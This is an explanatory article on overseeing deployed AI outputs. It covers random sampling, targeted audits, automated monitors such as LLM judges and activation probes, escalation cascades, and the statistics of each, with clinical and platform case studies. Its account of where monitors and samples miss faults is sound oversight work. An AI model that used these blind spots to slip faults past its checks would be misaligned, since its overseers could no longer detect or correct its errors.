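# How AI outputs are checked: random sampling, targeted audits, automated monitors and escalation

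## What does overseeing AI outputs involve?

Overseeing an AI system's outputs means checking them, judging whether they are acceptable, and acting when they are not. Companies and public bodies do this for systems such as chatbots, coding assistants and medical tools. A large service produces far more output than its staff can read, so someone has to decide which outputs to check, how to check them, and what to do when a check finds a problem.

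A hypothetical service gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 100 are faults. A fault is an output that a careful, informed reviewer would judge seriously wrong or harmful under the service's written policy. The base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are faults, is 0.1%. Staff have a review budget of 500 answers a day, or one in 200. If they picked those 500 at random, they would come across one fault every two days on average, and about 99 faults a day would go unread. Reading everything would take 200 times the staff. Nobody at the service knows how many faults there are, and finding out is part of the work.

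### Four mechanisms

A random sample is a set of outputs that staff pick by chance, with known probabilities. Reviewers read each output and record whether it is faulty. Because this selection doesn't favour any kind of output, the share of faulty outputs in the sample estimates the share among all outputs, including those with faults nobody had thought to look for.

In a targeted audit, reviewers focus on a group of outputs they believe are riskier than the rest. Suppose 5,000 of the day's answers concern doses of medicine and contain 40 of the 100 faults. Reviewers who check 500 of these answers will find four faults on average, eight times as many as they would find in a random sample of 500 from all the day's answers. This advantage depends on the reviewers being right about which outputs are riskier, and the audit misses the 60 faults elsewhere.

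A monitor is an automated check that scores or labels every output it receives. When the score passes a set threshold, the monitor flags the output as a possible fault. Some monitors are LLM judges, which are language models instructed to grade or label another model's output. Others are activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. A monitor can check all 100,000 answers. A monitor whose verdict immediately blocks or changes the output is called a filter.

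Escalation means passing a case to a stronger model or a person for a further decision. It handles cases that a monitor, a reviewer or a complaint has already raised, rather than searching the traffic for new ones. It often takes the form of a cascade, in which a check that uses few resources determines which cases go on to a check that uses more.

Deployed services combine these methods. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes how the company looks for customers who misuse the OpenAI models it hosts. Classifiers label prompts and outputs for harmful content, and other algorithms score patterns in each customer's use. A language model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and authorised employees may review cases where the automated review is not confident enough. If abuse is confirmed, Microsoft emails the customer, and it suspends them if the abuse is severe or continues. Because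 the sample includes only flagged material, reviewing it can show whether the classifiers' flags were correct but not what they missed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence of checks on the company's internal traffic: activation probes, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and then human review. OpenAI also audits that traffic to evaluate the monitoring.

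### Three jobs

Organisations check AI outputs to estimate how often faults occur, to catch individual faults, and to stop or repair any harm they cause. A checking mechanism can do one of these well and another badly.

Random sampling gives a rough estimate of the fault rate but catches few faults. In 30 days, staff at the invented service would read 15,000 randomly chosen answers and find about 15 of the 3,000 faults the service produced. The audit of medicine answers finds faults at a higher rate, four in 500 reviews (0.8%), but a manager who took that for the fault rate of the whole service would overestimate it by a factor of eight. The number of answers a monitor flags is also a poor estimate of the fault rate, since it changes with the threshold even when the answers stay the same.

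A reviewer can also catch a fault too late to stop it. If a reviewer finds on Thursday that Tuesday's answer gave the wrong dose, the user may have already taken that dose. A filter can block the answer before the user sees it, but someone has to read what the filter blocks to learn how often it was right.

Companies sometimes explicitly distinguish estimates from live traffic from results on deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from live traffic that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reports a test on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, in which automated grading found a new version of GPT-5 compliant with the desired behaviour 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw bad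 responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The test is useful for comparing the two models, but multiplying its 8% failure rate by the number of users would not give a count of harmful answers.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar division of labour. Classifiers run in real time and can steer an answer by adding instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Separate monitoring across many conversations measures how common particular harms are and detects misuse that is visible only in aggregate.

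### Before and after an output takes effect

Whether a check can prevent harm depends largely on when it happens. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a filter that the cloud provider's customers can run in two modes. In synchronous mode, the filter scans each piece of an answer before the user sees it, which delays the text. In asynchronous mode, the user gets the text immediately while the filter scans it in the background, so the user may read something inappropriate before the filter blocks the rest.

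An AI system carrying out a long task can also be checked partway through. OpenAI runs monitors of this kind on some of its training and testing, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the monitoring system pages the responsible staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

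Checks after the fact can take longer and draw on more context, and they suit cases where someone can undo the damage. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses this difference in timing to distinguish "control" from "oversight". Control covers operational measures that act before or during a system's use and aim to prevent failures. Oversight covers review after the fact, along with policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives firms a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight that is supposed to prevent harm therefore needs a control as well. For example, an alert about an anomaly can prevent harm only if the person who receives it can halt the system.

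Control requires either that engineers can specify limits in advance or that a person can judge on the spot. A fuel injector runs too fast for human supervision, but engineers can define everything it is allowed to do, which is hard to imagine for a chatbot that will discuss anything. Review after the fact requires that someone can detect failures. If it is also meant to repair them, someone must be able to reverse the consequences, as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

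Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends partly on where one draws the system's boundaries. Manheim and Homewood use the example of an automated factory line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees production if the line and the inspector are separate systems, but is part of the system's control if they form a single one. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, and ask only that the documentation state what the supervision is for and how it works. For the invented service, a filter that holds answers back is most naturally a control, and reading 500 answers the next day is oversight.

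*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more broadly, as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. On this definition, an automated monitor supports oversight but does not amount to it, and reading 500 answers a day is ineffective if it never changes anything, however carefully staff do it.

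The same framework divides oversight into at least three layers, which Gaube and colleagues illustrate from hospitals:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on a particular patient.
- **Systemic oversight** looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. A designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it.
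- **Compliance oversight** enforces regulations and contracts, including any legal duty to keep people in charge. A compliance officer uses patients' reports to order that developers retrain the model.

Manheim and Homewood would class much of the real-time layer as control, so the two papers use these terms differently. People working in each layer also need different things from the four mechanisms. A radiologist needs to know immediately which report is faulty, while a designer needs a reliable error rate over many months. Information can pass between the layers, as when a radiologist who keeps overriding the same error reports the pattern to the developers.

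### Four measures of a check

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to intervene. Any such check can be right, by flagging a fault or passing a sound output, or wrong, by missing a fault or flagging a sound output. In another example with invented numbers, a monitor reads 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are faulty.

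| | Faults | Sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of faults that the check catches, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it wrongly flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, 80 out of 125, or 64%.

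A false-positive rate of 5% means that the monitor flags 5% of sound answers. The share of its flags that are wrong can be much higher. In the table it is 36%, and it rises as faults become rarer. Suppose the same monitor, with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, reads the 100,000 answers of the invented service. It catches 80 of the 100 faults, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 sound answers. Staff now face 5,075 flags, ten times their review budget, and precision has fallen to 1.6%. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection of rare conversations by comparing it to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

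Low precision does not make the monitor worthless. Staff who read 500 of its flags at random would find about eight faults a day, where 500 answers from the whole traffic would yield half a fault. They could also raise the threshold and get fewer false alarms, at the price of missing more faults. (The calculation assumes that sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over unchanged from one body of outputs to another, which in practice they may not.)

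### Who decides what counts as a fault

Every number in the table depends on someone having judged which outputs are faulty. Reviewers can make mistakes, and competent ones also disagree about what counts as a fault. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response about mental health was desirable. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three human raters judged 52%, 54% and 70% of a medical AI's answers appropriate. An organisation would report that 30% or 48% of the answers were inappropriate, depending on whether it used only the most lenient rater or only the strictest.

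More training does not necessarily close the gap. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI-generated answers after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The psychiatrists rated the answers on eight factors, using five-point scales with written descriptions. Agreement on the individual factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most. On whether an answer respected the proper limits of an AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was content if the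 answer did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are defensible, but an average of the two scores would not represent either one.

Yet experts can agree on ratings. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians each rated the same 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, some of whom were at risk of suicide. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and all three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues scored 0.147 overall on a version of the same statistic.

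The form probably explains part of the difference. Bentley's clinicians worked through 30 specific items, and the most severe item that applied determined the rating, which left less room for a general impression. They also got feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, and they all worked for one company, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with varied backgrounds. Nobody has measured the effects of these factors separately. Reviewers who apply a policy in the same way will agree closely even if the policy draws the line in the wrong place.

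The invented service's 100 daily faults are counted under one policy. If a stricter policy added 50 more, all among answers the monitor had left unflagged, the monitor's sensitivity would drop from 80% to 53% even though the monitor itself had not changed. Similarly, OpenAI cautions that its definitions and measuring tools will keep changing, and that its later figures may not be directly comparable with its earlier ones.

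## What can a random sample reveal, and how large must it be?

The chance that a random sample contains a fault depends on the base rate, p, and the number of outputs that staff review, n. A randomly chosen output is sound with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n outputs are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the invented service, the fault rate p is 0.001 and the daily sample n is 500. The probability that all 500 answers are sound is 0.999^500, or 61%, so reviewers find at least one fault on 39% of days. They average 0.5 faults a day, rather than 0.39, because they find two or more on some days. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read 2,995 answers, which takes six days.

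The sample size needed to estimate a fault rate with a given precision hardly depends on the size of the service. If the service gave 10 million answers a day with the same fault rate, 500 random reviews would still find at least one fault on 39% of days.

### From a count to a rate

One day's sample of 500 reviews gives a very coarse estimate. The observed rate can only be a multiple of 0.2%, so it can never match the true rate of 0.1%. Staff get a better estimate by pooling 30 days of samples, which gives 15,000 reviews and about 15 faults.

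If staff find 15 faults, their estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.16%. The lower end is the fault rate at which a sample of this size would contain 15 or more faults only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would contain 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If staff repeated the exercise many times, at least 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. After a month's work, they can therefore estimate that the service produces between about 60 and 160 faults a day.

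Halving that range takes about four times as many reviews, because the relative margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of faults found. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, staff would need to find about 384 faults. Finding that many would take about 384,000 reviews, or more than two years of the review budget.

### When reviewers find nothing

On 61% of days the sample is clean, and a manager may want to know how reassuring that is. One way to answer is to look for the highest base rate at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

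(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n reviews find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If reviewers at the invented service find no faults in a day, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 600 faults a day, which is six times the real number.

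Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean results. Because developers often claim to have halved a problem, Kaur also examines how well a test with no failures can distinguish a given rate from half that rate. Finding no harm in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally probable would then give the higher one a probability of 44%, only slightly below the original 50%. The same arithmetic applies to randomly chosen live outputs, which have the advantage of resembling real use because they are drawn from it, while benchmark prompts may not resemble it.

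For a fault rate of one in a million, the rule of three requires three million reviews that find no fault. The invented service gives that many answers in a month but would need more than 16 years to review them. If faults occur at that rate, a year of sampling has only a 17% chance of finding at least one. For harms this rare, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

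In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review 600 of 20,000 real conversations, chosen at random, with a mental-health chatbot called Ash. Most of these researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. The clinicians, who did not know the results of the automated checks, found suicidal or self-harm content in six conversations, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.5% of conversations, or 100 of the 20,000.

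The same team also searched all 20,000 conversations with an LLM judge, and clinicians read the flagged ones that the product's own safety classifier had missed. This search found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash had offered no crisis resources. A random sample of 600 had about a 9% chance of including at least one of them. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample may miss rare but serious failures. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data, so even the 0.5% limit may not hold for other users.

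### Sampling within groups

In stratified sampling, staff divide the traffic into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. The invented service could treat its 5,000 medicine answers as one stratum and the other 95,000 answers as another. If staff sample in proportion to each stratum's size, they read 25 medicine answers and 475 others every day. A plain random sample would also include 25 medicine answers on average, but the daily number would often fall below 20 or above 30.

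Proportional stratification barely improves the estimate of the overall rate when faults are rare. Most of the uncertainty comes from whether the sample happens to include the few faults, and controlling the mix of topics does little to reduce it. The main benefit of stratification is ensuring that staff have enough reviews to report a separate rate for each group. After 30 days they would have read 750 medicine answers and found about six faults, which suggests a rate of 0.8%, against 0.06% elsewhere. They can also review a small or risky group more heavily, provided they weight the results by the group's true share of the traffic.

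### Faults with a common cause

Faults often come in clusters. An outdated dosage table, for example, might cause an error in every answer in a conversation about one drug. If reviewers pick whole conversations at random and read all the answers in each, they learn less from a second fault caused by the same table than from a fault in an unrelated conversation. The sample therefore gives a less precise estimate of the fault rate than the same number of answers picked individually at random.

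Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the outputs within a group are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different groups, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

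Suppose staff use their 500 daily reviews to check 50 conversations of ten answers each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 500 reviews give about as much precision as 263 independent ones. With 30 days of reviews, this clustering widens the interval around 0.1% from 0.06–0.16% to roughly 0.04–0.20%. If ρ were 1, the design effect would be 10 and each conversation would count as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that adjust for clustering, and warns that ordinary ones can make a language model's test score look more precise than it is.

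The loss can be large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt were correlated (ρ = 0.258), which gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

Staff may or may not need the correction, depending on how they draw the sample. If they pick 500 answers one at a time from the whole day's traffic, the ordinary interval for that day's rate is sound even if some faults share a cause. But shared causes still matter for predictions. Suppose all 15 faults in a month's sample came from one bad table that was live for two days. The sample would estimate that month's rate correctly, but it would be a poor guide to the next month because all the faults came from a single breakdown.

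### A random sample of live consultations

Few organisations have published the results of reviewing a random sample of a live AI system's outputs. One of the clearest cases comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians could press a button during a consultation to get advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o on diagnosis, tests and treatment. They used the tool in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024.

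For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,500 consultations in which clinicians had asked for the tool's fullest form of advice. They stratified the sample by patient age, in proportion to the size of each age group. A trained panel of Kenyan doctors assessed 1,469 of these records; nearly all the others were used to calibrate the panel.

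| Finding | Consultations | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contained a hallucination (fabricated or clinically inaccurate content) | 50 | 3.4% (2.5–4.5%) |
| Advice contained a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% (6.5–9.3%) |
| Of these, a major safety concern | 37 | 2.5% (1.8–3.5%) |

Clinicians wholly or partly adopted the harmful recommendation in 67 of the 115 cases, although follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients. The model is more than two years old and had no access to Kenyan guidelines, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method is more applicable to those systems than the rates are.

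Agweyu and colleagues chose a sample size of 1,500 to estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point, allowing for a design effect of 2. The margin of error is then 1.96 × √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,500), or about 0.01. The published intervals are about as wide as they would be for 1,469 independent consultations, with no design effect. That is defensible for these clinics in these months, because the team drew consultations individually. The hallucination rate is more uncertain when applied to other clinics. With a design effect of 2, its interval would run from about 2.2% to 5.0%.

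Proportional stratification also left some groups very small, with only 14 patients aged 60 or older. The doctors found no harmful advice among those 14, and the paper reports an interval of 0% to 0%. But finding no cases in 14 patients is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five, so the sample cannot show whether the tool was safe for older patients.

The results of a random sample also depend on what counts as a fault. One doctor contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and when the team re-examined the major cases, many turned out to be judgement calls. The choice of standard can matter far more than sampling error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied.

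Other organisations have reviewed live outputs without choosing them at random:

- **UC Davis Health.** Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians who had volunteered for a pilot to rate AI-drafted notes from their own visits on two days. The physicians rated 356 of 7,545 notes, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. Most physicians rated fewer notes than requested, and the paper warns that this could have biased the results.
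- **Kaiser Permanente.** Greene, in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, describes a pilot covering 63,000 patient encounters. Clinicians gave star ratings to the draft notes from 14% of them, and 7% of those ratings were one or two stars.
- **GOV.UK Chat.** During a pilot of the British government's chatbot, in which people asked 23,838 questions, staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It puts the chatbot's latest accuracy at 90%, but does not explain how staff chose the pairs.

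Kaiser Permanente's ratings covered about 8,800 encounters, six times as many as the Kenyan panel reviewed, but they are a weaker basis for estimating an error rate. Rating was voluntary, and the clinicians who rated a note may have had an unusually good or bad experience with it. Collecting more volunteered ratings would not remove that bias. Enlarging a random sample tends to bring the estimate closer to the rate that the same reviewers would find if they read everything.

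### Watching the rate over time

Staff who keep sampling in the same way can compare one month with the next. Targeted audits are less suited to this because their results also change when reviewers change where they look. Even with consistent sampling, small samples produce noisy trends. If the invented service's samples contained 15 faults one month and 25 the next, chance alone could easily explain the difference. Even if the true rate doubled, a standard test comparing the two months would detect the change only a little more than half the time.

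Managers will probably check the results every day rather than wait for the end of the month, and act when the numbers seem bad. These repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose managers raise an alarm whenever a day's 500 reviews contain three or more faults. If the base rate stays at 0.1%, this happens on only 1.4% of days, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is 35%.

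Recalculating an interval as the data accumulate has the same effect. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. Each new calculation is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. If staff calculate a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, the probability that at least one excludes the true rate is about 19% instead of 5%, and it keeps rising with further calculations. Staff who stop sampling at the first alarming result are therefore likely to be reacting to a fluke.

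A sequential test controls the overall risk of a false alarm across repeated checks of the data. The invented service could test whether its fault rate has risen from 0.1% to 0.3% by keeping a running score that starts at 1. Each fault multiplies the score by 3, because a fault is three times as likely under the higher rate. Each sound answer multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, which lowers it slightly. A day of 500 reviews with no faults therefore cuts the score to 37% of its previous value, while a day of 500 reviews with three faults raises it about tenfold.

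Staff raise the alarm if the score ever reaches 20. If the true rate is 0.1%, a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often they check the score. If the true rate has been 0.3% from the start, the alarm comes after about five days on average. It takes four faults to trigger the alarm on the first day.

In this version, a long run of good days drives the score close to zero, so a later rise in faults takes a long time to show. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes change-point methods for monitoring models after release. These are designed for a fault rate that shifts partway through. Setting them to detect a real change sooner also makes false alarms more frequent.

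Sequential methods can also produce a confidence band that remains valid however often the results are checked during sampling, but it is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose formula that would give a margin of about 1.5 percentage points after 15,000 reviews. That margin is too wide to be useful when the fault rate is 0.1%, so a service with rare faults needs a method designed for small rates.

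No statistical method lets staff apply old results to a new model without further assumptions. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) makes this point about reliability guarantees for deployed language models, noting that a threshold calibrated for one model gives no guarantee for its replacement. If the invented service switched models on day 16, the pooled rate for the month would average two systems and might not describe either one. Staff should report the two halves of the month separately and accept wider intervals.

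### Unknown faults and missed faults

A random sample can reveal faults that nobody knew to look for. In the Kenyan clinics, the model sometimes read "FGC" in a clinician's notes as "female genital circumcision", when the abbreviation meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood-oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which the doctors considered a misinterpretation at Nairobi's altitude. A team listing likely errors in advance might well have left out both.

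The formula for seeing at least one fault also applies to each unknown kind of fault. If an unsuspected problem affects ten answers a day at the invented service, a month of random reviews has a 78% chance of including at least one affected answer. If it affects one answer a day, the chance is 14%. The reviewer must still recognise the answer as faulty.

Random sampling still misses almost all individual faults, because on average it catches the same share of faults as the share of outputs that staff read. Staff at the invented service would have to read half its outputs to catch half its faults. In Kenya, if the 7.8% rate held for all 36,670 consultations in which clinicians used the tool, about 2,870 contained potentially harmful advice. The doctors on the panel saw 115 of these. Penda began recruiting those doctors in January 2025, long after the consultations had taken place.

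A small service can review a much larger share of its outputs. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is the protocol for a trial of a chatbot that advises heart patients after a procedure to open their arteries. Each week two clinical experts review a random 20% of its responses, which should include about a fifth of the faults. Trained researchers also read every interaction log daily to look for the rest.

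## How do targeted audits choose what to check, and what do they miss?

To target an audit, staff have to guess where faults are concentrated. They can base that guess on several kinds of information.

### Choosing the risk group

The simplest way to choose answers for a targeted audit is by subject. Staff at the invented service could use a list of drug names to find answers about medicine. They could also choose by user, checking answers given to children or to accounts that have received faulty answers before. Or they could choose by potential harm, checking answers where a mistake would be dangerous or expensive, even if mistakes are no more common there than elsewhere. They could also check answers after a model update, or when people start asking about something new, because nobody knows yet how well the system performs.

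Complaints lead staff to faults that users have noticed, but someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of harmful content people saw on the image-sharing platform Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some users don't report such content because they went looking for it.

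A risk score combines several signals about an output into one number, and staff concentrate on the outputs that score highest. A monitor can supply the score, as can a simpler program that has learned from past reviews. Broadwater and Broadwater tested a program of this kind in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026). They gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small language models, five times each, and trained a classifier to predict failures from the prompt's text. They then used the classifier to rank the prompts that had produced no failures. A separate run of 150 answers per prompt showed which of these prompts could fail.

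With the model Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 of 4,923 apparently safe prompts failed at least once in the longer run. The top-ranked tenth contained 201 of these failures, or 25.4%, compared with about 10% expected in a random tenth. With Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 40 of 214, or 18.7%. For Qwen, ranking prompts by their similarity to earlier failures worked almost as well. Checking the longest prompts first beat random choice for Gemma but did worse than random for Qwen, so a rule that works for one model may not work for its replacement.

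### What lies outside the group

The medicine answers at the invented service make up 5% of traffic and contain 40 of the day's 100 faults. Suppose staff build a risk score that finds faults better than selecting medicine answers does, so that the 5,000 highest-scoring answers contain 60 faults. If staff review 500 of these, they find six faults on average, twelve times as many as in a random sample of the same size from all traffic.

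The other 40 faults are among the 95,000 answers that staff never look at. Tripling the review budget would triple the number of faults found inside the group but uncover none of these 40. In Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's lay outside the top-ranked tenth.

### Why the audit's fault rate is not the system's

Six faults in 500 reviews is a rate of 1.2%. As with the medicine audit, that is a fair estimate for the group but far too high for the whole service. If staff improve the risk score, the rate rises even though the answers are no worse.

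The choice of cases also affects how accurate an automated check appears to be. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flags answers making unsupported claims about things that don't exist, such as an invented film. The scorer combines fixed rules with an LLM judge for ambiguous cases, and another language model supplied the reference labels. In an audit that deliberately included many difficult cases, the scorer's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was .667 on 81 answers to a neutral follow-up prompt. In an audit designed to be representative of the study, its precision for the same prompt was .958, with 23 of 24 flags right.

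Across all the prompts in each audit, precision was .681 on the difficult sample and .870 on the representative one. Sensitivity differed more, at 66% and 97%. The samples are small, and the 95% interval around .958 runs from about .80 to .99. The representative audit also gave six models equal weight, so it does not reflect any real service's traffic. Crayton concludes that an audit of hard cases can reveal failures but cannot estimate precision for the wider population without a justified sampling model and weights.

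### Weighting each result by its chance of selection

Staff can concentrate on risky outputs and still estimate the overall fault rate if they choose outputs by chance and keep track of the probabilities:

1. Give every output a known chance of selection above zero, with a higher chance for riskier outputs.
2. Draw the sample using those chances, and record the chance for each output drawn.
3. Count each fault as one divided by its chance of selection.
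4. Add up the counts and divide by the total number of outputs.

This works because a fault with a 1-in-20 chance of selection counts as 20 when it appears in the sample and as zero otherwise, so on average it contributes exactly one. Statisticians call the method inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose staff at the invented service divide their 500 daily reviews equally, with 250 from the 5,000 high-scoring answers and 250 from the other 95,000. A high-scoring answer has a 1-in-20 chance of selection, so each fault there counts as 20. Any other answer has a 1-in-380 chance, so each fault counts as 380. Over 30 days staff would find about 90 faults in the high-scoring group and three outside it:

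90 × 20 + 3 × 380 = 2,940

That is 98 faults a day, close to the true 100. If staff forgot the weights, they would divide 93 faults by 15,000 reviews and report a rate of 0.62%, six times too high.

How reviews are divided affects both the number of faults found and the precision of the estimate. In the table, the standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, as a share of the true number of faults.

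| Daily reviews in the group / outside it | Faults found in 30 days | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 / 475 (same as their shares of traffic) | 15 | 26% |
| 110 / 390 | 45 | 20% |
| 250 / 250 | 93 | 23% |
| 450 / 50 | 163 | 51% |
| 500 / 0 | 180 | No estimate possible |

Splitting reviews equally between the group and everything else finds six times as many faults as proportional sampling and gives a slightly more precise estimate. Putting 90% of the reviews into the group finds still more faults but makes the estimate unreliable, because each fault found outside the group then counts as 1,900 in the month's total. Staff would find none there in about half of all months and would then estimate about 60 faults a day, compared with about 123 in a month when they found one.

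A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. If the high-scoring group contained only five of the 100 faults, no more than its share of traffic, an equal split would still give the right answer on average, but the standard error would rise from 23% to 35%. Weighting cannot make up for outputs that could not be selected, so the last row has no estimate.

### Pinterest's daily system

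Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to measure how much content on its platform breaks its policies. The content comes from users rather than an AI system, but the statistical problem is the same. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content, so an item seen a million times counts more than one seen ten times.

Each item gets a sampling weight:

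w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here C is the item's number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small positive number ε keeps every item's chance above zero. Items without a score yet get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content can still enter the sample. An item's probability of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

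A language model then labels each sampled item as violating (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). The estimate adds up over the sampled items:

prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) ÷ Σ(C / p)

This is called the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel out of C/p, and each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε). An item with a risk score of 0.8 is therefore about eight times as likely to be sampled as an equally popular item with a score of 0.1, but then counts about an eighth as much. An AI service whose answers each have one reader could leave out the views and use only the risk score.

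Very uneven weights make a large sample behave like a small one. Pinterest tracks this with the effective sample size, where a = C/p for each sampled item:

effective sample size = (Σa)² ÷ Σa²

Ten equally weighted items have an effective sample size of ten. If one item has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 19² ÷ 109, or about 3.3.

Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, to test how strongly sampling could favour risky items. With 10,000 labels, raising γ, which controls that preference, from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. A few items with extreme weights dominated every estimate, which cut the effective sample size to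 about 1% of the actual one. The researchers recommend the smallest γ that brings in enough violations.

They also simulated a risk score that had become less accurate. Even when the score was much worse, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence on average, but the interval widened by 63%. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it did not reveal the lost precision. Staff also need to watch the number of violations found.

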